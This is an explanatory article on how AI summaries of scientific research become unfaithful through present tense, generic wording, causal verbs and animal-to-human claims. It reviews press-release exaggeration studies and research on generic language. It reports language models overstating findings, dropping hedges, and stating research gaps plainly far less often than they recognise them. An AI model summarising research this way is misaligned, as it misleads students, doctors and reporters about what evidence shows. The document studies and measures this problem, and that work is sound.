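# Tense, generic wording and causal claims as signs of unfaithful AI summaries of research

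## What makes a summary of research unfaithful?

An AI summary of research is a short restatement of a scientific paper by a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Students, reporters and doctors read such summaries instead of the papers. A summary can mislead them even if it invents nothing, by stating a finding more broadly or more firmly than the paper does. Researchers who study science news have sorted these exaggerations into types, such as changing the past tense to the present, presenting a correlation as a cause, or applying animal results to humans. The same types might also be used to grade how faithfully AI models summarize research.

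An invented finding makes the changes easy to see:

> Among 412 nurses followed for six years, higher coffee intake was associated with fewer strokes.

The paper that contains this sentence is the source. Four edits, each on top of the last, turn the finding into advice.

| Wording in the summary | What changed | What the summary asserts and the source did not |
|---|---|---|
| Among 412 nurses followed for six years, higher coffee intake is associated with fewer strokes. | Past tense became present tense | The pattern still holds today |
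| Coffee drinkers have fewer strokes. | The nurses, the six years and the comparison of intakes disappeared | The pattern holds for coffee drinkers in general, whatever their age, sex or job, and however little they drink |
| Coffee prevents stroke. | A causal verb replaced the association | Some people who drink coffee avoid a stroke they would otherwise have had |
| Drink coffee. | A report became a recommendation | The benefit outweighs the drawbacks of coffee for whoever is reading |

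Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 AI summaries with the scientific texts behind them. They say a summary can broaden a conclusion by using the present tense, leaving out the population or giving advice. They argue that a past-tense result refers to a particular sample, while the present tense extends it to the here and now. "Coffee drinkers have fewer strokes" is a generic, a statement about a whole kind with no quantifier such as "most" or "60%", and readers can take it to cover some, most or all coffee drinkers. Advice goes further, since researchers may have made no recommendation because their evidence was too thin. Peters and Chin-Yee's list leaves out causal verbs, which the studies of science news treat as a separate type.

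A summary can also be unfaithful by applying a result from animals to people. Suppose that researchers gave an experimental drug to half of 30 mice, chosen at random, and that the drug reduced brain damage after a stroke. An AI might summarize this as "The drug reduces brain damage in stroke patients." This finding is invented too, because the study didn't test whether the drug works in human brains at a dose people can tolerate. The causal verb "reduces" is sound, though, because the researchers decided which mice got the drug.

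### Faithfulness and factuality

A summary is faithful if it agrees with its source, whether or not the source is right. A statement is factual if it agrees with the world, or with the best evidence about it. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), a source text gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, and a model answers 1998. The answer is unfaithful even though it is true, because a faithful answer would have repeated the source's error.

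If a trial established that coffee prevents strokes, "coffee prevents stroke" would be factual but still an unfaithful summary of the nurses' study. The evidence on coffee and stroke is mixed. The review *Coffee consumption and cardiometabolic health* cites a 24-year follow-up of the Nurses' Health Study, in which people who drank four or more cups a day had 0.80 times the stroke risk of people who drank less than one cup a month. In *Tea and coffee consumption and risk of acute stroke*, Smyth, Hankey and colleagues found higher odds of stroke at high coffee intake and no association at low to moderate intake. A grader can check whether a summary is faithful by comparing it with its source, without weighing all the evidence on whether coffee drinkers have fewer strokes.

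Researchers often define faithfulness by entailment, the relation in which one text, if true, makes another true. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses D ⊨ s to mean that a document D entails a summary sentence s, and D ⊨ ¬s to mean that D contradicts s. The nurses' study neither entails nor contradicts "Coffee prevents stroke", so a checker that looks only for contradictions would not flag it. "Drink coffee" is a command, neither true nor false, so the entailment test applies only after someone rewords it as "people should drink coffee".

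Entailment also leaves room for dispute about outside knowledge. One summary in Ding and colleagues' collection says the golfer Jack Nicklaus won the Masters Tournament six times. The article mentions only green jackets, so a reader has to know that Masters champions receive one. Ding and colleagues put sentences in a separate category when the document entails them only in combination with outside knowledge. About 9% of the model-written sentences they examined belonged there.

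*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) accepts additions to a summary if they are true. For example, one model's summary of an article about a London mayoral election correctly gave the year as 2016, which the article never mentioned. However, over 90% of the additions by the models of that time were false. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) adds that checking summaries only against the source is unfair to human writers, who more often add background on purpose. On a set of science news summaries, the human versions scored below the average of five AI models when checked only against the source, but recovered when the checkers could consult outside knowledge.

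Peters and Chin-Yee take the stricter view that if a user asks only for a summary of a text, any departure from the breadth of its conclusions is a defect, even if the broader conclusion is warranted. The strict view seems better for exaggerations, because "coffee prevents stroke" credits the researchers with a result they never obtained, whereas a correct year attributes nothing new to them. A drawback of this view is that if the researchers who studied the nurses had themselves written "coffee prevents stroke" in their abstract, a summary that repeated it would be perfectly faithful.

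An answer's grade can depend on which of the two standards the grader applies. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had people and then language models label 900 AI answers to general questions. The people labeled the answers for factual correctness. For most pairs of judging and answering models, the judging model's labels were closer to the human ones when its instructions asked for factual correctness instead of support in a reference answer.

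### What a study can support

The 412 nurses are a sample, the people the researchers measured. The population is the larger group someone wants to draw a conclusion about, such as all nurses or all adults. *What's the Risk* points out that a sample must be reasonably representative of its population before a risk found in the sample can be applied to the population. A sample of working nurses, for example, does not represent retired men well.

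The nurses' study is also observational, because the researchers recorded how much coffee people drank and did not assign it. *What question are we trying to answer?* gives two main reasons why an association in such data does not by itself show a cause. The order of events may be unclear. Nurses who already felt unwell might have cut down on coffee, in which case poor health lowered their coffee intake and the coffee did not affect their health. Or the association may be spurious. For example, the number of stork pairs correlates with human births in European countries, but good economic times might increase both.

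A third factor of this sort is a confounder. According to *Ten Rules for Conducting Retrospective Pharmacoepidemiological Analyses*, a confounder has a link with the outcome, has a link with the exposure (here, coffee), and is not an effect of the exposure. Age could meet all three conditions. Suppose that coffee has no effect at all, that 1% of younger nurses and 5% of older nurses have a stroke, and that the younger ones drink more coffee:

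- The heavy drinkers are 150 younger and 50 older nurses. Their expected stroke rate is (1.5 + 2.5) / 200, or 2%.
- The light drinkers are 50 younger and 162 older nurses. Their expected stroke rate is (0.5 + 8.1) / 212, or about 4%.

Heavy drinkers have half the stroke rate of light drinkers, and coffee did not prevent a single stroke.

Researchers can adjust for confounders such as age only if they measured them. A randomized controlled trial addresses this limit by randomly assigning people to drink coffee or not. *Mendelian Randomisation* explains that, in large enough groups, chance spreads known and unknown confounders evenly, so a difference in strokes suggests that coffee made the difference. A trial on nurses could therefore justify the verb "prevents", but it would not by itself justify omitting that the participants were nurses, since they may not represent other people. Causal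 wording and breadth of population thus need separate checks.

### How a language model shortens a paper

Early summarizing programs were mostly extractive, meaning they copied important sentences from the source, with tense, subject and verb unchanged. Language models write abstractive summaries, which *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) describes as newly generated text. The model produces the summary piece by piece, choosing each piece as a likely continuation of the source, the instructions and the words already written. In Lyu and Ke's *Not too long do read* (2025), five models condensed 35,621 abstracts, mostly from biology and medicine, and 88% to 93% of the three-word sequences in their summaries did not occur in the abstract, compared with 95% for summaries by human researchers. Because the model writes new sentences, it has to choose the tense, subject and verb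 of each one, and any of these choices can exaggerate the finding.

Shortening a finding also tends to remove its qualifiers, because the sentence is grammatical without them. The coffee finding is still a complete sentence without "among 412 nurses followed for six years", but it is useless without "coffee" or "strokes". Readers need the qualifiers to judge the evidence. As Siddique, Shaw and colleagues (2024) write in *Hidden*, the details of data and methods in science "give conclusions their probative meaning".

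Measurements from finance fit this account. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, split company filings into single facts and sorted them into headline facts, context (caveats, comparisons, offsetting news) and boilerplate. Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but 9% in the AI summaries, which were about 4% as long. The loss was smaller for shorter documents, where more fitted into the same space. Some summaries changed the investment judgment that a second model drew from the filing. Adding the missing context to those summaries restored the original judgment in 37% of cases, while adding boilerplate or randomly chosen facts restored it in 16–19%.

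AI summaries also often drop hedges, the words that signal uncertainty. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, had three models summarize hospital notes and pathology reports. In 38–42% of the findings that the summaries kept, the model dropped the hedge and stated the finding as definite, so that "possible pneumonia" could become "pneumonia". Models added doubt in only about 2%. Explicitly telling the models to preserve uncertainty reduced the loss of hedges to 24–29%. These percentages are approximate because Du and colleagues extracted the hedges with a program that reviewers found right in 82% of the cases they checked, but errors of that size are unlikely to explain why models removed doubt so much more often than they added it.

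Lack of space cannot be the whole explanation, however. Liu and colleagues found that human summaries were shorter relative to their sources than those of five recent models, yet had more modifiers per noun phrase. Not every modifier limits a finding, but the comparison suggests that a writer can shorten a text considerably and still keep qualifying detail. Inability to detect overstatements doesn't fully explain them either. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested six frontier systems on open research questions. The systems overstated what related papers had established, but recognized most of those overstatements when asked to check the papers' full texts separately. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of 40 questions to be unstudied, but stated this plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers.

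The rating instructions in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) count a sentence as consistent with its source even if it omits specific details or uses broader terms, as long as it preserves the original information. A rater following them could accept "coffee drinkers have fewer strokes".

### Odds ratios

Research on exaggeration, like medical research generally, often reports results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The probability of an event is the number of cases in which it happens divided by the number of all cases, while its odds are the number of cases in which it happens divided by the number in which it doesn't. A fair coin has a 1 in 2 probability of landing heads, and odds of 1 to 1.

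*Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* (Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues, 2011) discusses a trial of drug labels in which 11 of 14 doctors made a dosing error with one label and 3 of 14 with the other. The ratio of the probabilities is 11/14 divided by 3/14, or 3.7, so an error was 3.7 times as likely with the first label. The odds of an error were 11 to 3 and 3 to 11, which gives an odds ratio of 13.4. That number is also correct, but it does not mean that an error was 13.4 times as likely.

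The two ratios nearly agree when the outcome is rare: 2 cases in 100 against 1 in 100 gives a ratio of 2 for the probabilities and 2.02 for the odds. They drift apart as the outcome becomes common. If p is the probability in the comparison group and OR the odds ratio, then

ratio of probabilities = OR / (1 − p + p × OR).

Peters and Chin-Yee report that AI summaries were "nearly five times more likely" than expert-written ones to contain broad generalizations, based on an odds ratio of 4.85. If half of the expert summaries had contained one, that odds ratio would mean that 83% of the AI summaries did, which is still a large difference but only 1.7 times as many.

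Newspapers have made the same mistake. Knol and colleagues describe a study that reported an odds ratio of 0.6 for referral to a heart examination, both for Black patients compared with white patients and for women compared with men. A newspaper wrote that Black patients and women were "40% less likely" to get a referral, when the true figure was 7%. An AI summary could exaggerate a finding in this way without making any of the changes in the coffee example. It could use the past tense, describe the right patients, and include no causal verb or advice.

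## What did the studies of science news count as exaggeration?

The best-known scheme for classifying exaggeration comes from a Cardiff University study of whether exaggerated health news starts with journalists or with the universities whose work they cover. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) collected 462 press releases about health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011. For each release, they found the original journal article and any national press stories, which totalled 668. They counted an exaggeration whenever a release or story went further than the article.

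Comparing a press release with its journal article measures faithfulness, much as comparing an AI summary with its source does. Sumner and colleagues did not judge whether the journal articles were right. They suspected that many already claimed too much. If so, the study's figures understate how far the news departed from the evidence.

### The Cardiff scales

The team looked for three kinds of exaggeration: advice to readers, causal claims from correlational research, and conclusions about humans from research on animals. For each kind, coders rated the article, the release and the news stories on an ordered scale. A release or story counted as exaggerated if it was rated higher than its article.

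The causal scale has seven levels. Coders used it only for observational studies, where a causal verb is hard to justify.

| Level, from weakest to strongest | Example |
|---|---|
| No statement | The text does not relate wine to cancer |
| No relation | Wine does not raise cancer risk |
| Correlational | Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates |
| Ambiguous | Drinking wine linked to cancer risk |
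| Conditional causal | Drinking wine might increase cancer risk |
| Can cause | Drinking wine can increase cancer risk |
| Unconditionally causal | Drinking wine increases cancer risk |

The invented study of nurses and coffee would be classed as "correlational", and "Coffee prevents stroke" as "unconditionally causal". Much smaller changes also counted as exaggeration, such as changing "associated with" to "linked to".

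Advice had four levels: none, implicit advice, explicit advice to someone other than the reader, and explicit advice to the reader. A remark that exercising with a friend makes a child more likely to keep fit is implicit advice. A recommendation that clinics adopt a screening test is explicit advice, but to doctors rather than the reader. "Drink coffee" would be explicit advice to the reader, the highest level.

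For studies of animals, cells or computer simulations, coders noted whether the main statement was explicitly non-human, implicitly human or explicitly human. Sumner and colleagues class "a pregnant mother's stress level affects the brain of her unborn baby" as implicitly human, since the mother could be a rat, and a sentence about "a pregnant woman's stress" as explicitly human. The team included this category because, by one estimate they cite, less than 10% of non-human research reaches clinical use in people.

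The coders graded the causal claim in a release or news story from its title and first two sentences, where news writing puts its main point. For the journal article, they used the strongest statement anywhere in the abstract or discussion. This makes a release less likely to count as exaggerated. For example, if an article's abstract reports an association but its discussion once uses the word "prevents", a release that opens with "prevents" does not count as exaggerated.

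### Tense and generic wording were not Cardiff categories

None of these scales measures tense. "Coffee intake was associated with fewer strokes" and "coffee intake is associated with fewer strokes" get the same rating, whether or not the sentence mentions the nurses. The interest in tense and generic wording comes from separate research on scientific writing. For example, *Generics in science communication* counts a sentence as generic only if it is in the present tense, as in "statins reduce cardiovascular events". A Cardiff coder would grade the verb "reduce" in that sentence and ignore the missing "some" or "many".

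The list "past tense to generic present, correlation to cause, animals to humans" therefore combines types of exaggeration from two research traditions, and the Cardiff results provide no evidence about the first type. The list also omits advice, the only type that both the Cardiff team and Peters and Chin-Yee studied. Peters and Chin-Yee's work on AI summaries belongs to the research on generic language.

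### How often press releases exaggerated

The Cardiff team applied its scales to two more collections of press releases. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) covers 534 releases from eight journals, including *The Lancet*, *Science* and *Nature*. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeats the original study with 348 releases that the same 20 universities issued in 2014 and 2015. The table gives the share of releases that went beyond their articles, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets to show the uncertainty due to the limited number of releases.

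| Type of exaggeration | University releases, 2011 | Journal releases, 2011 | University releases, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% (33–46%) | 23% (17–28%) | 51% (40–62%) |
| Causal claims from correlational data | 33% (26–40%) | 21% (15–27%) | 27% (21–35%) |
| Conclusions about humans from non-human research | 36% (28–46%) | 11% (5–17%) | 21% (15–30%) |

Each percentage covers only the releases to which the scale applied. The 40% for advice in 2011 means 85 of the 213 releases where the article, the release or a news story gave any advice. Those 85 are 18% of all 462 releases. The abstract of the 2014 paper gives 40% as the share "of the press releases" without this limit, which is the same kind of omission as dropping the nurses from the coffee finding. *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases* (2021) repeats the figure in that form.

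Journals' press releases exaggerated less than universities' did. Researchers usually have less say in a journal's release than in their own university's, so this difference doesn't fit many scientists' assumption that researchers restrain their press officers. Sumner and colleagues therefore looked for the explanation in the habits and pressures of the press offices. They also doubted that most exaggeration was deliberate. They called it "message creep", which can happen when a writer is only trying to make the language simpler and more direct.

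Researchers and press officers told the Cardiff team that they sometimes avoided mentioning animals so as not to identify animal research facilities. In 2014 most of the universities signed an agreement to mention animal research in their press releases, and Bratton and colleagues think this probably explains the fall from 36% to 21%. This motive doesn't apply to AI summaries, so these rates are a poor guide to how often models make the same change.

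### Do exaggerated releases cause exaggerated news?

In 2011, 81% of news stories exaggerated a causal claim when the university's press release had done so, compared with 18% when it had not. The next table gives both shares for all three collections, with the share for exaggerated releases first in each pair.

| Type of exaggeration | University releases, 2011 | Journal releases, 2011 | University releases, 2014–15 |
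|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 58% and 17% | 46% and 25% | 49% and 60% |
| Causal claims from correlational data | 81% and 18% | 80% and 26% | 82% and 16% |
| Conclusions about humans from non-human research | 86% and 10% | too few cases | 72% and 9% |

The 2014 paper reports the first column as odds ratios of 6.5, 20 and 56. The corresponding ratios of probabilities are about 3.4, 4.5 and 9, which is still a strong association for every type of exaggeration.

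These figures come from observational research, like the nurses' study of coffee and strokes, so they do not show that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Sumner and colleagues point out that the subject or wording of some journal articles may make exaggeration more likely, so a press officer and a journalist could each overstate them independently. The press officer Matt Shipman described another confounder to National Geographic. A researcher prone to exaggerate may do it both in the release and in interviews with reporters.

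The Cardiff team tested this with an experiment. For *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) received draft releases from nine British press offices and randomly chose which to edit. In one set of edits, they suggested cautious wording for observational studies and direct causal wording for experiments. The press offices could refuse. The analysis covered 312 releases. Headlines fitted the evidence in 56% of stories based on releases in the groups with such suggestions, compared with 52% for the other releases. For the stories' main claims, the shares were 62% and 60%, a difference that chance could easily produce.

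The trial was a weak test of whether press releases affect news, because press offices had already become more careful on their own. The main claim was suitably worded in 91% of the releases with suggestions and 82% of those without. When Adams and colleagues ignored the random assignment and sorted the releases by their final wording, 67% of stories fitted the evidence after a well-worded release and 39% after a badly worded one. If that 28-point gap were entirely causal, a 9-point difference between the groups of releases would change the news by only 2 or 3 points, about as much as the trial found. The trial's result is therefore compatible with either a large effect of releases on news or no effect.

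Caveats also seem to carry over from press releases into the news. Combining their university and journal collections, Sumner and colleagues found that 46% of stories about correlational research contained a caveat about cause if the release had one, compared with 10% if it did not. Releases with such caveats were no less likely to get into the news. The coders recorded caveats separately from the main claim, so a release that opened with "Coffee prevents stroke" would count as exaggerated even if a later paragraph explained that the study could not show a cause.

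### Why the result for advice failed to repeat

In the 2014–15 collection, stories were slightly less likely to exaggerate advice after an exaggerated release than after other releases, but the study found no clear association (odds ratio 0.7, confidence interval 0.3 to 1.5). Bratton and colleagues had far fewer cases than the original study, but they attributed the lack of a clear association mainly to the definition of exaggerated advice.

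Suppose researchers find less disease among people who eat chocolate. The scheme was meant to catch a press release that tells people to eat more chocolate, but it also counts a warning not to eat too much as exaggeration, because the article lacks that advice. Advice can also be coded as exaggerated when it is adapted for a different audience. If an article for doctors recommends that they discuss a treatment with patients, a newspaper may reasonably suggest that patients ask their doctor about it, and the coders would record this as a step up the scale.

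Researchers can check whether a causal verb fits the study's design and whether a claim about humans fits the species in the experiment. They can't check advice this way because nothing in a study's methods corresponds to it, which is one reason the team left advice out of its next paper.

### Did the first study change press releases?

That paper, *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020), compares releases from the first half of 2014 with releases from the first half of 2015, just after the original study came out. The team removed all references to the year so the coders would not know which period a release came from. A release counted as overstated if it used "causes" or "can cause" for correlational data and the article did not. The rate fell from 28% (16–45%) to 13% (6–25%).

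The evidence that publicity caused the fall is thin. The confidence interval for the odds ratio starts at 1.03, barely above 1, which would mean no change. A similar analysis of the 2011 releases gave 19%, so 2014 may have been an unusually bad year. Bratton and colleagues mention chance, staff turnover and other criticism of health news as possible explanations. The later trial fits a real change in practice, since its press offices used more cautious wording in their drafts than they had in 2014 and 2015, but these offices had volunteered for a study of cautious wording.

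The share of news stories with overstated causal claims fell from 30% to 20%, but the fall was not statistically significant. Bratton and colleagues show that we should expect a modest fall even if press releases do shape the news. About 70% of stories overstated causal claims when the release did, compared with about 15% when it didn't. At those rates, about 30% of stories would be overstated if 28% of releases were (0.70 × 28 + 0.15 × 72), and about 22% if 13% of releases were.

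### Judging the wording against the study itself

In their trial, the Cardiff researchers judged wording by the design of the study, but in their other comparisons they did not count a release as exaggerated if it only repeated an overstatement from its article. This exemption is large, because an estimated 40% of the 168 observational articles that Bratton and colleagues examined for the 2020 paper already made causal claims.

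Haber, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Causal language and strength of inference in academic and media articles*, instead measured exaggeration against the strength of the study. They took the 50 health studies whose news coverage people shared most on Facebook and Twitter in 2015, and 64 media articles about them. Reviewers trained in causal inference examined each study for confounders, missing data, unsuitable statistics and limits on whom the results apply to. They then judged how strongly the study supported a causal conclusion and whether the wording matched.

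The reviewers rated the support as low or very low for 70% of the studies and as high or very high for only 6%. They judged the causal language too strong in 34% of the academic articles and 48% of the media articles. The paper is inconsistent about what the 48% measures. Its abstract compares the media articles with the strength of the evidence, as the instructions to reviewers did, while its results section compares them with the language of the academic articles. In a separate tally that clearly made the second comparison, 55% of the media articles used stronger causal language than the academic article, 39% matched it and 6% used weaker language.

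The reviewers also found that 58% of the media articles misreported the study's question, results, intervention or population. This category is broader than what the Cardiff scales cover and includes changes of scope. None of the percentages applies to health news in general, because Haber and colleagues chose the most shared articles, which may be popular partly because of their strong claims.

### What made the categories codable

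In the 2014 study, a second coder repeated the work for about a quarter of the texts. The two coders agreed on 91% of their answers, with a kappa of 0.88 (kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, and 1 is perfect). These figures somewhat overstate how reliably the scheme identifies exaggeration, because the coding sheet also asked for many other details. *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news* (Bossema, Burger and colleagues, 2019) reports that coders agreed on whether a causal claim was exaggerated for 89.5% of the press releases and 75.4% of the news stories. Two trained people therefore disagreed on about one news story in four, and a grading scheme would need that judgment.

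Even so, this is a good result for a judgment about wording, partly because the coders graded a single main claim. Eagle and Sherry (2026), in *Discordance in causal terminology between scientific papers and subsequent press releases*, show the problems with skipping that step. They adapted the Cardiff scale to 61 releases about a brain disease linked to repeated head impacts, but averaged the points for every causal word in a text. By this measure, 64% of the releases were more causal than their abstracts. The most extreme case is based on one scored word in the release and two in the abstract. The word "effect" gets the maximum of two points wherever it occurs, apparently even in "no effect".

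Ordered levels also helped, since a coder only had to decide which of two statements ranked higher. But seven levels were more than the scale needed. Readers do not consistently rank "associated with", "linked to" and "might increase", so Bossema and colleagues merged them into one level, leaving five. Buhse, Rahn and colleagues (2018), in *Causal interpretation of correlational studies*, also used five categories for German medical news. Merging levels lowers the measured rate of exaggeration. For causal claims in the 2011 releases, it fell from 33% to 19% when researchers counted only "can cause" and "causes" as overstatements.

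The third thing that helped coders was having the article itself. They could check whether a release went further than the article without deciding what the evidence justified. Haber and colleagues asked their reviewers to make that judgment, which took each reviewer three to six hours per study. Two reviewers agreed on the strength of a study in 58% of cases, using a five-level scale. They also rated the causal language of each academic article as a whole, rather than that of one main claim. On this they agreed in 47% of cases, even though the scale had only three levels, but their ratings were rarely more than one level apart.

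The Cardiff method is also slow. Coding a press release with its article and news stories took three to four hours, and the 2016 collection took about 700 full days. Li and colleagues later reused the 2014 codes to train the first program for predicting the strength of a claim.

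## What do tense and generic wording tell a reader?

The Cardiff scales do not account for tense or generic wording. Whether a grading scheme should penalize a change from "the nurses who drank more coffee had fewer strokes" to "coffee drinkers have fewer strokes" depends on what readers conclude from each sentence.

### Why people accept "ducks lay eggs"

Most ducks do not lay eggs, because males and immature females cannot, yet "ducks lay eggs" sounds true. Khemlani, Leslie and colleagues, in *Do ducks lay eggs?*, use sentences like this one to show that no quantifier captures the meaning of a generic:

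- "All" is too strong. "Tigers are striped" is true despite a few albino tigers without stripes.
- "Most" fails in both directions. "Lions have manes" is true although fewer than half of lions have one, while "books are paperbacks" sounds false although over 80% of books are.
- "Some" is too weak, because "birds are female" sounds false.
- "All normal" would make "lions have manes" false, since there is nothing abnormal about a lioness.

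Many linguists still look for a rule that determines when a generic is true. *Differentiation and Generic Sentences* (2025) places Greg Carlson and Manfred Krifka in this tradition, which usually assumes that a generic contains a silent operator resembling a quantifier. In one version, a generic is about all normal members of a relevant subset, such as mature female birds for "birds lay eggs". In Ariel Cohen's theory, the alternatives to the predicate determine the subset. For "ducks lay eggs", the alternatives are other ways of producing young, so only ducks that produce young count, and those ducks lay eggs.

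*Generics and Alternatives* (2020) replaces the question of truth with a degree to which people can assert "Gs are f":

P(f | G) − P(f | alternatives to G)

Here P(f | G) is the share of the kind with the feature, and the other term is the same share for comparable kinds. "Ducks lay eggs" gets a positive score if laying eggs is more common among ducks than among the animals people compare them with.

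The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie, who co-wrote *Do ducks lay eggs?*, thinks generics do not depend on numbers in this way. They express a basic kind of generalization, which children use in speech at least a year before they use quantifiers. On her account, people accept a generic if the feature is characteristic of the kind, as egg-laying is of ducks. They also accept it if the feature is striking, usually because it is dangerous, and at least some members have it. For example, people accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" even though fewer than 1% of mosquitoes do. Otherwise, they accept a generic only if most members have the feature, as in "cars have radios".

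In a small experiment, Khemlani and colleagues tested a few such sentences on 28 students. The students accepted generics about striking features 68% of the time, although they estimated that only 36% of the kind had the feature. They accepted generics about majority features equally often, and estimated that 80% of the kind had those features. Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024), in *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, found that danger makes people more willing to accept a generic, but probably by less than earlier work suggested. People also accepted some of the textbook examples less readily than linguists do. *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?* (2026) describes a hypothesis that benefits may have a similar effect to dangers. If so, people would accept generics about health findings especially easily.

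The same reasoning applies to "statins reduce heart attacks". Suppose 4 in 100 people would have a heart attack without a statin and 3 in 100 have one with it. Only 1 person in 100 benefits, but the generic still sounds true because lowering the risk is characteristic of statins. In the formula above, the kind is statins and the alternatives are other drugs. The score is high if nearly all statins have the effect and few other drugs do, even if few patients benefit. Adding a quantifier does not necessarily help. *Generics in science communication* classes "many statins reduce cardiovascular events" as non-generic, but "many" refers to the number of statins, so the reader still can't tell how many patients benefit.

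Generic claims allow exceptions, so a patient who has a heart attack despite taking a statin does not refute "statins prevent heart attacks." For the same reason, a generic claim in a summary will rarely contradict its source. If it misleads, it does so through what readers infer from it.

### How broadly people read generics

The best-known evidence on these inferences comes from an experiment by Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman (2010). Cella, Marchak and colleagues (2022) describe and repeat it in *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds*. The experiment used invented animals, so participants had no prior knowledge of them. Participants who read "Lorches have purple feathers" estimated, on average, that about 95% of lorches have them. Others were told that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of lorches have purple feathers, then judged whether that generic sentence was true. The percentages at which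 they accepted it averaged about 70%.

Participants often accepted the generic when fewer than half of the animals had the feature, so the average does not show a cutoff at 70%. Someone who accepted the generic at all five percentages would average 50%. When the sentence began with "most", the two averages matched, so the gap seems to come from the generic wording. Cella and colleagues found an equally large gap for invented groups of people, in four studies with 665 participants.

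Because of this gap, a claim can become broader without anyone lying. A writer who knows that a drug helps 30% of patients may sincerely write "the drug helps patients", and a reader may conclude that it helps nearly all of them. Brandone, Gelman and Hedglen (2015) give the example "parrots carry psittacosis", from which a listener would reasonably conclude that most parrots have the disease.

One explanation, from Tessler and Goodman, is that listeners take a generic to mean that the share of the kind with the feature is above some threshold. The threshold is 50% for "most" but vague for a generic, and listeners assume it is high unless they know something that suggests otherwise. If this is right, the 95% for purple feathers is close to a worst case, and people who know something about a treatment should read a generic about it more narrowly.

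### Tense and genericity

The usual definition of a generic combines two features that can vary separately: the present tense and a subject that is a whole kind.

| | Past tense | Present tense |
|---|---|---|
| A particular group | The nurses who drank more coffee had fewer strokes. | The nurses who drink more coffee have fewer strokes. |
| A kind | Coffee drinkers had fewer strokes. | Coffee drinkers have fewer strokes. |

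Under the usual definition, "coffee drinkers have fewer strokes" is a generic, but "coffee drinkers had fewer strokes" is not. However, the past tense does not by itself limit a sentence to a sample. "Mammoths ate grass" is about mammoths in general. "Coffee drinkers had fewer strokes" could mean the coffee drinkers in the study or coffee drinkers in general at some earlier time, and a reader can only tell which from the context. "The nurses who drink more coffee have fewer strokes" is in the present tense but covers only those nurses.

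An AI summary can change only the tense of a finding, or it can also change the group the finding describes. In one example from Peters and Chin-Yee, the source reported that bariatric surgery "was associated" with less cancer among adults with obesity. DeepSeek wrote "is associated" but still referred to adults with obesity. In another example, the source reported that disinformation "had strong detrimental effects" on participants' beliefs about climate change, and ChatGPT-4 wrote that it "undermines individuals' beliefs". A grading scheme with one category for "past tense to generic present" would put both summaries in that category, although only ChatGPT-4 replaced the participants with people in general.

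A generic can also be about a narrow group. One study concluded that a vaccine "is safe, well-tolerated, and highly effective" in children aged 2–71 months. This generic leaves open how many of these children the vaccine protects and whether the result holds in other countries.

### Generics in research articles

Many generics in summaries could come from the sources. DeJesus, Callanan and colleagues (2019) found that almost 90% of the psychology articles they examined summarized their results with a generic in the title, highlights or abstract (reported in Clelland and Haigh, *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research*, 2025). "Group discussion improves lie detection" is a typical example.

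Generics are less common in leading medical journals. Peters, Sherling and Chin-Yee (2024), in *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research*, read the full text of 533 studies from four journals and looked for generics in statements about each study's own results. They found at least one in 46% of the articles, from 12% in *JAMA* to 77% in *The Lancet*. House style may explain part of this difference. *JAMA* tells authors to avoid overgeneralization, while *The Lancet* asks for a "general interpretation" of their results.

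Articles with generics did not have larger samples, or samples from more countries, than articles without them. Peters and colleagues infer that many of the generalizations lacked support. Researchers may have other grounds for generalizing, such as biological reasons to expect a vaccine to work the same way everywhere. However, only about 10% of the articles that generalized gave any reason to expect similar results across nationalities. Of the articles that mentioned limits on how widely their results apply, 52% still made at least one general claim.

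The review also covered 143 summaries that *NEJM Journal Watch* published for doctors, presumably written by people. Of these, 48% contained generics, about the same share as among the articles. These summarizers do not seem to have made the research sound more general than its authors did, so their summaries are a useful standard for AI summaries. Because so many of the articles contain generics, a generic in a summary may repeat one from the article's discussion section. A grader who compares the summary only with the results in the abstract would wrongly count it as an exaggeration.

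### Does the past tense narrow a claim?

Peters and colleagues coded past-tense statements of results as restricted to the people studied. Callanan, a co-author of the psychology study, made the same assumption in telling UC Santa Cruz (2019) that researchers should consider describing participants' behavior in the past tense to emphasize that the findings may not apply to other groups.

Callanan and colleagues' experiments on readers only partly support this advice. They showed people titles and summaries in generic form, in the past tense ("group discussion improved lie detection") or with a qualifier such as "some". TheScienceBreaker's *How scientists communicate* reports that such subtle cues influenced how important readers found the research. But Clelland and Haigh point out that in four of the experiments, people rated past-tense and generic versions as equally important. A difference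 appeared when participants saw two versions of the same summary and had to choose the more important one, whereas someone reading an AI summary normally sees only one version.

Clelland and Haigh tested 101 adults on 18 real headlines about health research. Each participant read six headlines in the original generic form, such as "Plasma Therapy Helps Critically Ill Covid-19 Patients", six with the verb in the past tense ("helped") and six with "some" before the patients. On average, participants estimated that 54% of such patients would benefit when the headline was generic, 55% when it was in the past tense and 50% when it included "some". Their judgments of generic and past-tense headlines also did not differ clearly on importance, the number of people studied, or how likely the finding was to hold for people from diverse backgrounds.

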